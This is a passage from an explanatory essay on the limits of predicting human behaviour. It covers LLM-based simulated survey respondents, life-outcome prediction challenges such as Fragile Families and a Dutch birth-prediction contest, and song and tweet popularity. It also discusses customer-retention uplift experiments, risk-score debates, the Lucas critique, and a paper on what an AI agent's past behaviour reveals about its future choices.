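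The two measures can give different results because twins can rank people correctly and still get their answers wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full history might answer 3 and 5. Every one of these answers is off by one point, but only the twins with the full history show which person feels less in control.

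The twins did not reliably predict averages either. For a typical outcome, their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which is more than the effect of the blood donation film. The researchers calculate that a sample of about ten real people would estimate the average equally well.

They describe five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

- Insufficient individuation means that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of their own human counterparts.
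- Stereotyping means relying too much on demographics. Twins with the full history answered more like twins with only the 14 demographic facts than like the people themselves.
- Representation bias is a difference in accuracy between groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious habits.
- Ideological bias shifted answers in particular directions. The twins expressed more trust in other people than their counterparts did, for example, and were more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants.
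- Hyper-rationality means that the twins knew and reasoned too well. On factual questions they tended to give perfect answers, and they didn't reproduce some well-known biases in how people choose between products.

In an exception to the last of these, the twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected) in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. The classic result was probably in the model's training data. A test that uses only famous experiments can therefore make simulated people look more human than they are.

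The twins were too alike, and how much this matters depends on what they are used for. A good prediction leaves out the unpredictable part of an answer, so predictions should vary less than answers do. If the best available prediction has a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, its standard deviation should be a fifth of the standard deviation of the answers. Making the twins more varied could therefore make them less accurate. But a researcher who uses them in place of a sample of real people needs realistic variation, and will otherwise see more agreement than exists.

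The histories may also contain too little relevant information. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional learning algorithm on the same histories, together with up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did well by comparison, since they had seen no answers to the new questions and still matched the correlation the algorithm reached after training on about 180 people. But the algorithm's low correlation suggests that even a much better language model could not have learned much more from these histories.

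### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The 85% and 0.2 figures differ largely because the first is an accuracy divided by people's own consistency and the second is a correlation. An earlier test of twins from the panel that Peng and colleagues used reported 72% accuracy, or 88% after dividing by consistency, so these twins can also score high on the first measure.

The studies also calculate correlations differently. Park and colleagues compare one person's answers with the simulation's across many questions, while Peng and colleagues compare many people's answers to one question. Nearly everyone cares more about their family than about the design of postage stamps, so a model can do well on the first measure without any information about the individual. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality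 traits, although their errors were as large as if they had predicted the average score for everybody. Peng and colleagues' measure is usually the relevant one for predicting who will buy a product or vote for a candidate.

But some of the disagreement is real. When Park and colleagues checked for insufficient individuation, their best simulations matched the person 73% of the time and matched a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found the reverse. Interviews can't explain the difference, because simulations based on survey answers alone were just as accurate in Park and colleagues' study. The newer language model may have contributed, but Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.232.

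The questions probably matter most. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, and a person's views on these can be predicted well from their other answers. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about unfamiliar things, such as a particular job advertisement. Park and colleagues also went beyond stated attitudes in their economic games, and their extra information didn't help there either.

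### The case for commercial simulation

Companies already sell simulated people for market research and policy testing. One of them, Simile, grew out of Park's research and has raised $100 million. Park and two of his co-authors founded it, and a third co-author holds shares. They designed the study and collected its data before the company existed. In *Predicting human behaviour*, the psychologist Tom Stafford quotes Simile's aim of building a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale".

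The case for such a product doesn't depend on perfect accuracy. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and a company could reuse such data for many later questions. It could also compare dozens of messages in simulation and pay to test only the best few on real people. The models can also improve. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, which two of Simile's founders helped to write, training on past responses made predictions 36% closer to the distribution of real answers, even for studies left out of the training.

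Stafford describes the researcher Dokyun Lee's objection that customers most want predictions about new situations, but a model learns from old ones, and nobody can check its answers about a new situation until real people have faced it. Stafford concludes that the models will be useless for anything truly novel, which goes too far given how well GPT-4 predicted unpublished experiments, which were new to it. But those were new examples of a familiar kind of study, in which Americans read something and answer questions about it.

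Companies and researchers often test a model on one set of questions and then trust it on related ones, an approach that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls "validate-then-simulate". How much they should trust it depends on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones. The evidence supports using simulations to rank messages in survey experiments much more than it supports using them to predict what a particular customer will do with their own money. It does not come close to showing that simulations can predict behaviour in "any situation".

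## Why life outcomes and popularity are hard to predict

Most of the predictions described so far were about what people would click, choose or answer within moments or weeks. Predicting how a life will go over several years is harder, even with much more information about the person.

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers received 12,942 facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and used them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results. Although 160 teams took part, the best R-squared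 was only 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2026). The winning models were only modestly better than a regression with four features that an expert had picked.

### 484 outcomes

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell and colleagues, including Salganik, used data from the same study to predict 484 facts about the children and their families at age fifteen. These ranged from whether a teenager had taken honours courses to whether the home was dark inside. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using more than 15,000 features.

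The median R-squared was 0.03. For an outcome that affects 20% of teenagers, a model could reach this score by correctly dividing them into two halves, one with a 13% risk and the other with a 27% risk. That might help a charity decide where to spend its money, but it would be of little use for predicting what will happen to a particular child. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

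The median skill relative to a rule that used one feature was 0.01, and it was only 0.06 even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The single-feature rule sometimes beat the model chosen from thousands, because with so few families it is hard to tell which model is best.

A few outcomes were much more predictable:

| Outcome at age fifteen | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents were married to each other | 0.63 |
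| Height | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 |
| Skin colour | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 |

These are mostly physical characteristics or circumstances that change slowly, and none is something the teenager decided to do. Facts about parents alone had a median R-squared of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for facts about the teenager alone. Scales that combine several questions were slightly more predictable than other outcomes, at 0.06 compared with 0.02. Epstein found the same benefit of averaging in people's daily records, but here it was small.

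### Who will have a child?

Teenagers' lives may be unusually unsettled, and a few thousand families is a small sample for a learning algorithm. A Dutch challenge focused on adults and provided far more data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used information from 2020 and earlier to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

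Some models used government registers of income, education, jobs, housing and family ties, with about four million people in the training data. Others used a detailed survey, which had known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data and 395 in the held-out data.

Most people don't have a child in any given three years, so a model could be right about most of them by never predicting a birth. The organisers therefore used a score called F1, which combines precision, the share of predicted births that happened, with recall, the share of actual births that the model predicted:

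F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model has an F1 score of 1. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, so its F1 was 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / (0.55 + 0.64) ≈ 0.59. The best survey model had a similar recall (66%) but a much higher precision (91%).

| Method | Survey F1 | Register F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a birth for everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Basic demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
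| Stated intentions alone | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best models scored three times as high as the demographic model, which used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. But the demographic model is a weak baseline, because predicting a birth for everyone would have scored higher. The first row of the table gives the score for that prediction, calculated from the share of people who had a child (22% in the survey and 15% in the registers). The demographic model predicted a birth only when the estimated chance was above 50%, so it presumably missed most births.

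People's own plans are a much better baseline. A model that used only one question, about whether and when people intended to have children, scored 0.64, and most of the survey models did no better. Two of the survey models performed substantially worse when Sivak and colleagues retrained them without this information.

The survey's lead over the registers is overstated, because F1 tends to be higher when births are more common. After the researchers adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, with a margin of error that includes the registers' 0.59. But the survey model made smaller errors than the register model when both predicted the same people. The answers of about a thousand people were therefore at least as useful as the official records of four million.

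### What the gap below the ceiling shows

To estimate how much of the error was due to chance, the researchers simulated a population with the ages, partnerships and intentions of real women in the survey. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child tried to conceive throughout the three years. Chance determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a birth. Contraception also failed at random, so some couples who did not want a child had one.

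They then trained a model on the simulated people. The model had all the information that mattered apart from chance, so chance caused all of its errors. For the survey, it scored 0.94 when failed contraception caused 1% of births and 0.86 when it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.

The gap between 0.76 and this ceiling suggests that the simulated kinds of chance don't explain all the errors. Better data or models may not remove the rest, because the simulation leaves out break-ups, illnesses, lost jobs and changes of mind, some of which may be impossible to foresee. But the ceiling may also be too low, since medical data might predict some of the fertility differences that the simulation treats as chance.

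The size of the gap is also uncertain because the held-out data include only 395 people. The margin of error runs from 0.68 to 0.83 for the best model and from 0.81 to 0.92 for the lower ceiling, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

### Danish lives as text

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues were more optimistic in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), where they argue that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with sufficiently detailed data. Their model, life2vec, processes a person's life events much as Meta's recommender processes a viewing history. It turns each payment, job or hospital diagnosis in Denmark's registers into a short sentence of coded words, with the date and the person's age. The researchers first trained the model to fill in missing words and recognise whether events were in the right order, and then to predict which people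 aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between yes-or-no predictions and yes-or-no outcomes. This version adjusts for people whose fate was unknown, for example because they had emigrated. The score was 11% better than those of the models it was compared with. Squaring 0.41 gives 0.17, close to the best R-squared for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge. The comparison is rough, because yes-or-no predictions discard some of the information in a model's probabilities, but it suggests that the two results are more similar than they seem.

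Freiesleben and Zezulka give life2vec's accuracy as about 78%. This is presumably its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that the model predicts correctly. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* lists this measure. Nearly everyone in this age group survives four years, so a model that always predicted survival would be right far more than 78% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

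The model was more likely to miss deaths that were further in the future. Savcisens and colleagues also looked at five people who died after the model had rated them low risk. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack.

The Dutch challenge provides a more direct comparison, because one team adapted life2vec to predict births. The adapted model scored 0.57, the same as a large language model given people's records as ordinary text. The winning register model used decision trees, a much older method, and scored 0.59. Treating lives as text therefore did not improve predictions, at least for births.

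### Two sources of error in one life

To find out why the Fragile Families predictions had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted.

They divide prediction error into irreducible error and learning error, their term for model error. If a group consists of all the children with the same recorded features, then

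average squared error = average of (outcome − group average)² + average of (group average − prediction)²

The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the learning error.

One of the children, whom the researchers call Charles, went to an online school. The model predicted an average grade of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. He usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could keep an eye on him, but in the term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. His mother eventually found out and stopped it, and his grades recovered.

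Suppose that children with exactly the same recorded features as Charles averaged 3.0. The model's prediction was then 0.15 too high for the group, and that part of the error is a failure of learning. The remaining 1.25 is the difference between Charles and children who looked the same in the data. No algorithm could have removed it using records that ended when he was nine. The 3.0 has to be assumed because probably no other child in the study had the same 12,942 answers.

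Irreducible error can also come from things the survey could have recorded but didn't. Lundberg and colleagues describe a girl who did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each day. The survey didn't cover this help. Another girl chose "not very close", the lowest option available, to describe her relationship with her mother. Her answer couldn't show that the two physically fought and that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

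Such explanations are easier to find once the outcome is known. Plenty of children play video games in basements and still get good grades. The researchers who led the interviews didn't know the children's grades beforehand, but the families did.

This division helps explain why more data does not always help. Adding people to the dataset can reduce only the learning error. Adding features can reduce the irreducible error, but it also makes learning harder because fewer people share each combination of answers. In the Dutch challenge, the best register model hardly improved when trained on more than about 100,000 people. Data on people's intentions would probably have helped it more than millions of extra cases.

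### Would better data solve the problem?

Freiesleben and Zezulka object that low scores don't show that lives are inherently unpredictable. As in Yan and Rahal's argument about the final limit, researchers would first have to rule out poor models and poor data as the cause. The Fragile Families Challenge had a wide range of models, but its dataset had three times as many features as families, and the interviews revealed gaps in the data. The people studied were also poorer than most Americans and at a volatile age. Other outcomes, such as whether students drop out, have been easier to predict. One study predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with an R-squared of 0.53.

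This objection is correct, but the possibility of better data doesn't justify expecting high accuracy. When Sivak and colleagues added the register model's predictions to the best survey model, its F1 rose only from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both survey and register data.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone could collect enough data. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises his example of two people falling in love, which might depend on that morning's weather as well as on their childhoods. Sunstein concedes that a system that knew everything might succeed, so his argument is about practical limits, not chance in nature. The article wrongly says the Fragile Families predictions were for the following year, when they were for six years ahead.

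Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that, with the data researchers typically have, predictions of many life outcomes will beat chance but remain inaccurate, especially for young and marginalised people. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion well. Public services may do better than the Fragile Families models when they predict only weeks or months ahead. However, Cantrell and colleagues point out that such services must also predict for later years, when the patterns in their training data may no longer hold.

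### Eight versions of the same chart

Nobody can rerun Charles's childhood to see how often he ends up in the basement, but researchers have done something close to this for the popularity of songs.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website called Music Lab. About 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

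The worlds had the same songs and similar visitors but different hits. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see the download counts. Among those who could, it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish at almost any rank. Seeing the counts also widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads.

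This is unusually direct evidence of a limit on prediction, because even someone who knew exactly how much people liked each song on its own could not have predicted where "Lockdown" would rank in a particular world.

### How small accidents grow

A simple model shows how chance can make popularity hard to predict. Suppose a site offers two equally good songs and starts each with one download. Each visitor downloads one of them, and the chance of choosing a song equals its share of the downloads so far. The first visitor is equally likely to choose either. If she picks song A, it has two of the three downloads, so the next visitor chooses it with a probability of two-thirds. Her chance choice has made every later visitor more likely to choose A.

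After 1,000 visitors, every possible split of their downloads is equally likely, from all for A to all for B, so there is about a 50% chance that one song has at least three-quarters of them. If the visitors had ignored each other and chosen at random, each song's share would typically have been within two percentage points of 50%. Independent random choices cancel out, but here each choice influences the ones that follow.

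Real listeners also care about the music, so other people's choices usually influence them less than in this model. The best songs in Music Lab rarely failed, because new listeners kept choosing them for their quality, whatever their early download counts were.

### Predicting which tweets will spread

Martin, Hofman and colleagues studied popularity outside the laboratory in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They then predicted how many times users would retweet each one, using only information available before it was posted.

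Information about a tweet's content alone gave an R-squared below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the user had received in the past raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data. This past average alone predicted almost as well as all the features together.

Martin and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining variation is probably due to chance. Their result is weak evidence for this because their measures of content were crude. They recorded the website, the subject and, for links that users had shared before, how well the earlier tweets had done. If a link was new, there was no way to tell from the data whether, for example, a joke was good or dull.

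Their simulation is better evidence. In an artificial network of seven million users, each person who shared an item had a fixed probability of getting each contact to share it too, which depended on the item's appeal. The researchers ran the process repeatedly from identical starting points, so only chance could cause differences between runs.

When all items were equally appealing, a predictor who knew their appeal and who had posted each one could reach an R-squared of about 0.93. When appeal varied by 15% around its average, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the predictor still knew every item's appeal exactly. This is probably because more appealing items sometimes spread very widely, and the size of these large cascades depends heavily on luck.

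A predictor who had to estimate an item's appeal would do worse than one who knew it. In one version of the simulation, where all items were equally appealing, R-squared fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30% of the true value. The exact limits apply only to the simulated network, and they depend on the use of R-squared, which gives great weight to the few largest cascades.

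### Waiting for early success

Popularity is much easier to predict once something has started to spread. In the example with two songs, nobody could have predicted the winner at the start. But if 70 of the first 100 visitors download song A, its long-run share will typically be within about five percentage points of 70%. A forecaster can work this out without hearing either song. The shares settle because each new download changes them less than the one before.

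Martin and colleagues call predicting eventual success from early success "peeking", and treat it as a different task from predicting success in advance. A film's opening-weekend takings are a good guide to its total takings, and a studio can use them to adjust its marketing, but not to decide which film to make. Studies that report accurate predictions of popularity have often relied on peeking, so their results don't show that anyone could have picked the hits in advance.

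### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Karl Popper thought part of the future was unpredictable for a different reason. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history. Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so he invents it.

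The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To predict a new idea, a person has to say what the idea is.
2. Anyone who can say what it is already has the idea.
3. Therefore nobody can predict an idea that no one has had yet.

The first step is true only of detailed predictions. People can predict what an invention will do without knowing how to build it, as many did in the nineteenth century when they expected flying machines. The conclusion also applies only to ideas that are new to everyone. A teacher who knows Pythagoras's theorem may correctly predict that a pupil will work it out that afternoon, so a well-informed observer could predict many ideas that are new to a particular person.

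The remaining unpredictability still matters for forecasts over many decades. A researcher in 1950 might have guessed that people would spend more of their leisure time looking at screens, but she could hardly have predicted how long they would spend on short-video feeds, which nobody had thought of yet.

But the argument doesn't explain the failures described above, because school grades, births and retweets were all familiar when researchers tried to predict them. MacIntyre separately lists pure chance as a source of unpredictability, and chance is a much better explanation of why "Lockdown" came first in one world and 40th in another.

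## Why predicting behaviour is not the same as knowing how to change it

Suppose a phone company can afford to offer a discount to only one of two customers. Customer A has a 60% chance of leaving without the discount and a 58% chance with it. For customer B, the chances are 30% and 15%. A model that predicts who will leave would correctly rank A first. But the discount lowers A's chance of leaving by only two percentage points and B's by fifteen, so the company should offer it to B.

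The discount is also better value when offered to customers like B. Suppose it costs the company £20 for each customer who stays. Of 100 customers like A, 42 stay, at a cost of £840, but only two of them would otherwise have left, so the company spends £420 for each customer saved. Of 100 customers like B, 85 stay, at a cost of £1,700, and 15 of them would otherwise have left, so each customer saved costs about £113. If keeping a customer is worth £200, the company gains from offering the discount to customers like B and loses money by offering it to customers like A.

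The size of the effect depends on two things:

effect = risk without the action × share of that risk that the action removes

Suppose customer A has a 60% risk of leaving and customer B has a 30% risk. If an action removes 1/30 of A's risk and half of B's, it lowers A's risk by 2 percentage points and B's by 15. Perhaps A is moving abroad, while B has only seen a cheaper offer. Choosing people by their risk works well if the action removes about the same share of everyone's risk, but you can't tell from a risk model whether it does.

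### What past records leave out

A model trained on past records estimates P(leave | features), the chance that a customer leaves given what the company has observed. To decide whether to give the customer a discount, the company needs P(leave | features, do(discount)), the chance that they leave if it gives them one, and also the chance that they leave if it doesn't. The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks something that a person sets rather than only observes.

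The two can differ even when the records show who got a discount. Suppose the company's staff gave most of their discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave:

| Customers | With discount | Of whom left | Without discount | Of whom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like A | 900 | 522 | 100 | 60 |
| Like B | 100 | 15 | 900 | 270 |
| All | 1,000 | 537 | 1,000 | 330 |

Customers with a discount left more often than customers without one (54% compared with 33%), even though the discount lowered everyone's risk of leaving. An analyst can correct for this by comparing customers of the same type with and without the discount. But if staff gave discounts to people who sounded angry on the phone, and nobody wrote that down, the analyst can't work out the true effect from the records.

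More accurate predictions of behaviour don't show how to change it. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), which otherwise treats prediction as the basis of machine learning, accepts that knowing how likely an outcome is given what we observe doesn't tell us how likely it would be if we intervened. Getting from one to the other takes assumptions or a research design that prediction can't supply. The paper also warns about features that predict an outcome because they result from it. A customer who asks how to transfer her number to another company is very likely to leave, but making the instructions harder to find wouldn't make her want to stay.

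### Experiments on keeping customers

Companies can measure the average effect of an offer with an A/B test. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes such a test with 64,147 customers of a South American mobile phone company. All of them would have saved money over the previous three months on a more expensive plan that included more credit. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend the switch and offer extra credit.

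Over the next three months, 10.0% of the group the company phoned switched provider, compared with 6.4% of the customers it left alone. The campaign therefore drove away roughly 1,900 people, more than twice the 828 who accepted the offer. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the calls disrupted the habit that had kept some customers from leaving, and reminded others how much they had been overspending. The company had correctly worked out which plan would suit its customers, but not how they would react to hearing about it.

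Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, proposed choosing which customers receive a retention offer by their estimated response to it. A company first tests the offer on a random sample of customers. It then uses the results to train a model that estimates how much the offer changes the chance of leaving among customers with similar histories. Finally, it sends the offer to the remaining customers with the largest estimated benefit.

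Ascarza used data from two experiments. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit, and a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letters. According to the American Marketing Association's award announcement, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by their predicted response to the offer instead of their risk of leaving reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, making the offer to the riskiest customers increased the share who left. As Grewal (2019) notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, these comparisons are simulations using the experiments' data, so neither company ran the two methods side by side.

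Choosing whom to contact by their predicted risk can still do some good. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes an experiment in which a telecommunications company identified customers who were likely to leave and put a random subset of them on a list to be phoned. Being on the list reduced a customer's chance of leaving by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. The calls therefore worked on these customers, but other customers might have responded more.

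Keeping the most customers may not be the most profitable aim either, since some spend far more than others. The Rotterdam School of Management describes a model that estimates how much profit an offer to each customer would add, after subtracting the offer's cost. These estimates determine how many customers to contact. In two field experiments, this method was significantly more profitable than the companies' existing ones.

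### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. The umbrella decision requires knowing only how likely rain is, but the decision about the dance requires knowing whether dancing causes rain.

Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The value of doing slightly more of X is then

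dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on the outcome. An umbrella, for example, is useful only if it rains, so the decision-maker has to predict Y to calculate this term. The second term is the value of any change in the outcome that the action causes. It is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. The rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so its first term is zero. The phone company's discount is closer to a rain dance, because it is meant to change what the customer does.

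The main real example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year gains little from it. The researchers used 3,305 facts from insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% of patients did, compared with 43.5% of the riskiest 1%. (The paper's text gives 56% for the riskiest group, which seems to be the share who survived.) The researchers calculated that giving the riskiest tenth of operations to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year.

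It would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. The calculation also uses survival to measure benefit, but some high-risk patients might be in more pain and have more to gain. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answer this by showing that physiotherapy, injections and doctor's visits for joint pain didn't vary much with predicted risk. These are only indirect signs of how much a patient would benefit, so even this carefully chosen example is not quite an umbrella problem.

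### The dispute over deciding by risk score

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that umbrella problems are common. They criticise any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples and examined eight closely, including tools used in bail decisions, child protection, hiring and lending.

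One objection to risk scores is that they don't show what would help. A student may be likely to leave school because she is struggling, or because her family is moving to another city, and extra teaching would help only in the first case. A high score for child maltreatment may reflect abuse or only poverty, which money could relieve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Wisconsin, where schools received dropout scores with no guidance on how to act on them. A 2023 evaluation by Juan Perdomo and colleagues found that these scores ranked students accurately by risk, but could not rule out that the scores had no effect on graduation.

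Wang and colleagues have six further objections:

- The outcome in the data is often a poor substitute for the one that matters. Bail tools, for example, predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.
- The training data may come from a different population. In some places that used one American bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data, so it made people seem far too dangerous.
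- Predictions about people's lives are often inaccurate.
- Errors can fall more heavily on some groups than others, and a technical fix for one measure of fairness can worsen another.
- People have little chance to challenge a score they can't understand.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

They conclude that developers should have to justify each system before anyone uses it. They suggest alternatives such as sorting people into simple public categories, as American states did when COVID vaccines were scarce, or holding a lottery among everyone who qualifies.

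The usual reply is that the people who now make these decisions may do worse. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) describes evidence from New York City, where judges decide who should wait for trial in jail. By law, they must consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Judges jailed about 10% of the defendants whose predicted risk was close to zero, and released nearly half of some groups whose predicted risk was about 80%. In a simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk allowed up to 40% fewer detentions with no increase in crime or missed court dates. The simulation first appeared in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who argue that judges treat irrelevant details as informative.

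Bail suits prediction unusually well because a defendant in jail can't skip a court date, so ranking defendants by that risk also ranks them by how much detention would reduce it. This isn't true of gentler measures. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances. The people whom a reminder helps most may be forgetful rather than high-risk, and a model built to decide on detention won't identify them.

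The simulation also has weaknesses. Researchers only know whether released defendants appeared in court, so they have to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done. Judges may ignore a new tool's advice. Ludwig and colleagues, one of whom runs the research centre that helped New York update its tool, therefore recommend more development and testing rather than immediate expansion. Their reply to Wang and colleagues is convincing for decisions like detention, where somebody has to rank people by risk anyway, but it doesn't help a school that has accurate dropout scores and doesn't know how to act on them.

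### When the policy changes

Predictions also depend on what people were doing when the data were collected. *From algorithms to action* (2024) points out that a medical model typically estimates a patient's risk assuming doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions. In an example that Wang and colleagues repeat, a hospital's model rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. These patients did have better results, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. If the hospital had stopped sending them there because of their low-risk rating, it would have removed the care that led to those results.

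Records from one policy contain little evidence about actions that the policy rarely took. If the phone company had given a discount to every customer like A, its records couldn't show what such customers do without one. If it had given discounts at random to 10% of customers like B, an analyst could estimate the result of giving them to all such customers by counting each recipient ten times. But the estimate would rest on a tenth of the data, and this method can't work for an action that the company never tried.

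In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described a further problem, now called the Lucas critique. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect to happen.
2. What they expect depends partly on the policy in force.
3. So a change of policy can change how people decide, including the patterns that economists found in earlier data.
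4. Economists therefore can't safely use those patterns to predict what a new policy will do.

Households tend to save much of a one-off tax rebate but spend most of a tax cut they expect to last. An economist with data only on one-off rebates could measure people's spending perfectly and still badly underestimate how much a permanent cut would raise it.

Even a randomised experiment can fail to predict the effects of a lasting policy. If the phone company tests its discount for one month, it learns how customers respond to a surprise discount. If it then offers the discount every January, some customers will come to expect it and may threaten to leave in December. Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same when a policy changes, such as people's tastes and the available technology. His argument shows that old patterns may break down, but not how often or how badly, which depends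 on the case.

### What past behaviour can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out exactly how much an observer can infer from an AI agent's past behaviour about how it will behave in a new situation. They make generous assumptions. The agent always chooses the action it expects to give the best result, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the situation it was trained in. The observer can see the agent's choices, their results and how well each result scores on the agent's goal.

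In a simplified version of their medical example, an AI chooses between two treatments, X and Y, to help as many patients as possible recover. Among the 40% of patients with a certain blood pressure, everyone recovers with X and half recover with Y. Doctors now plan to give all patients another drug that brings their blood pressure to this level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The data cover only the 40% who already had this level. The other 60% might all recover at the new level, or none of them might, so the recovery rate across all patients is between 40% and 100% for X, and between 20% and 80% for Y. Because these ranges overlap, an AI could believe that either treatment is better without contradicting the data, and an observer can't tell which it will choose.

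If 90% of patients had already had this blood pressure, the ranges would have been 90% to 100% for X and 45% to 55% for Y. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose Y. In general, the observer can rule out an action if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another action. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for changes of this kind, the observer can draw no stronger conclusion from behaviour in the original situation. Data from other situations can narrow the ranges. But if the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any action.

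Much of the negative result also applies to people. They often have mistaken beliefs and don't always choose what they expect to be best, and nobody can directly observe how much they value a result. Dropping the paper's assumptions to allow for this leaves more explanations that fit the data. The ranges became wider when Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs to be slightly wrong, or let it pursue a goal that only roughly matched the recorded one.

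The guarantees that an agent will avoid some action don't carry over as easily, because they depend on those assumptions. The ranges, however, allow for every logically possible explanation, including very strange ones. Researchers know a good deal about people in general and can ask them what they would do, so they may predict behaviour in a new situation much better than these limits suggest. The extra accuracy comes from this added information, not from the person's record alone.

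### Effects that are hard to measure

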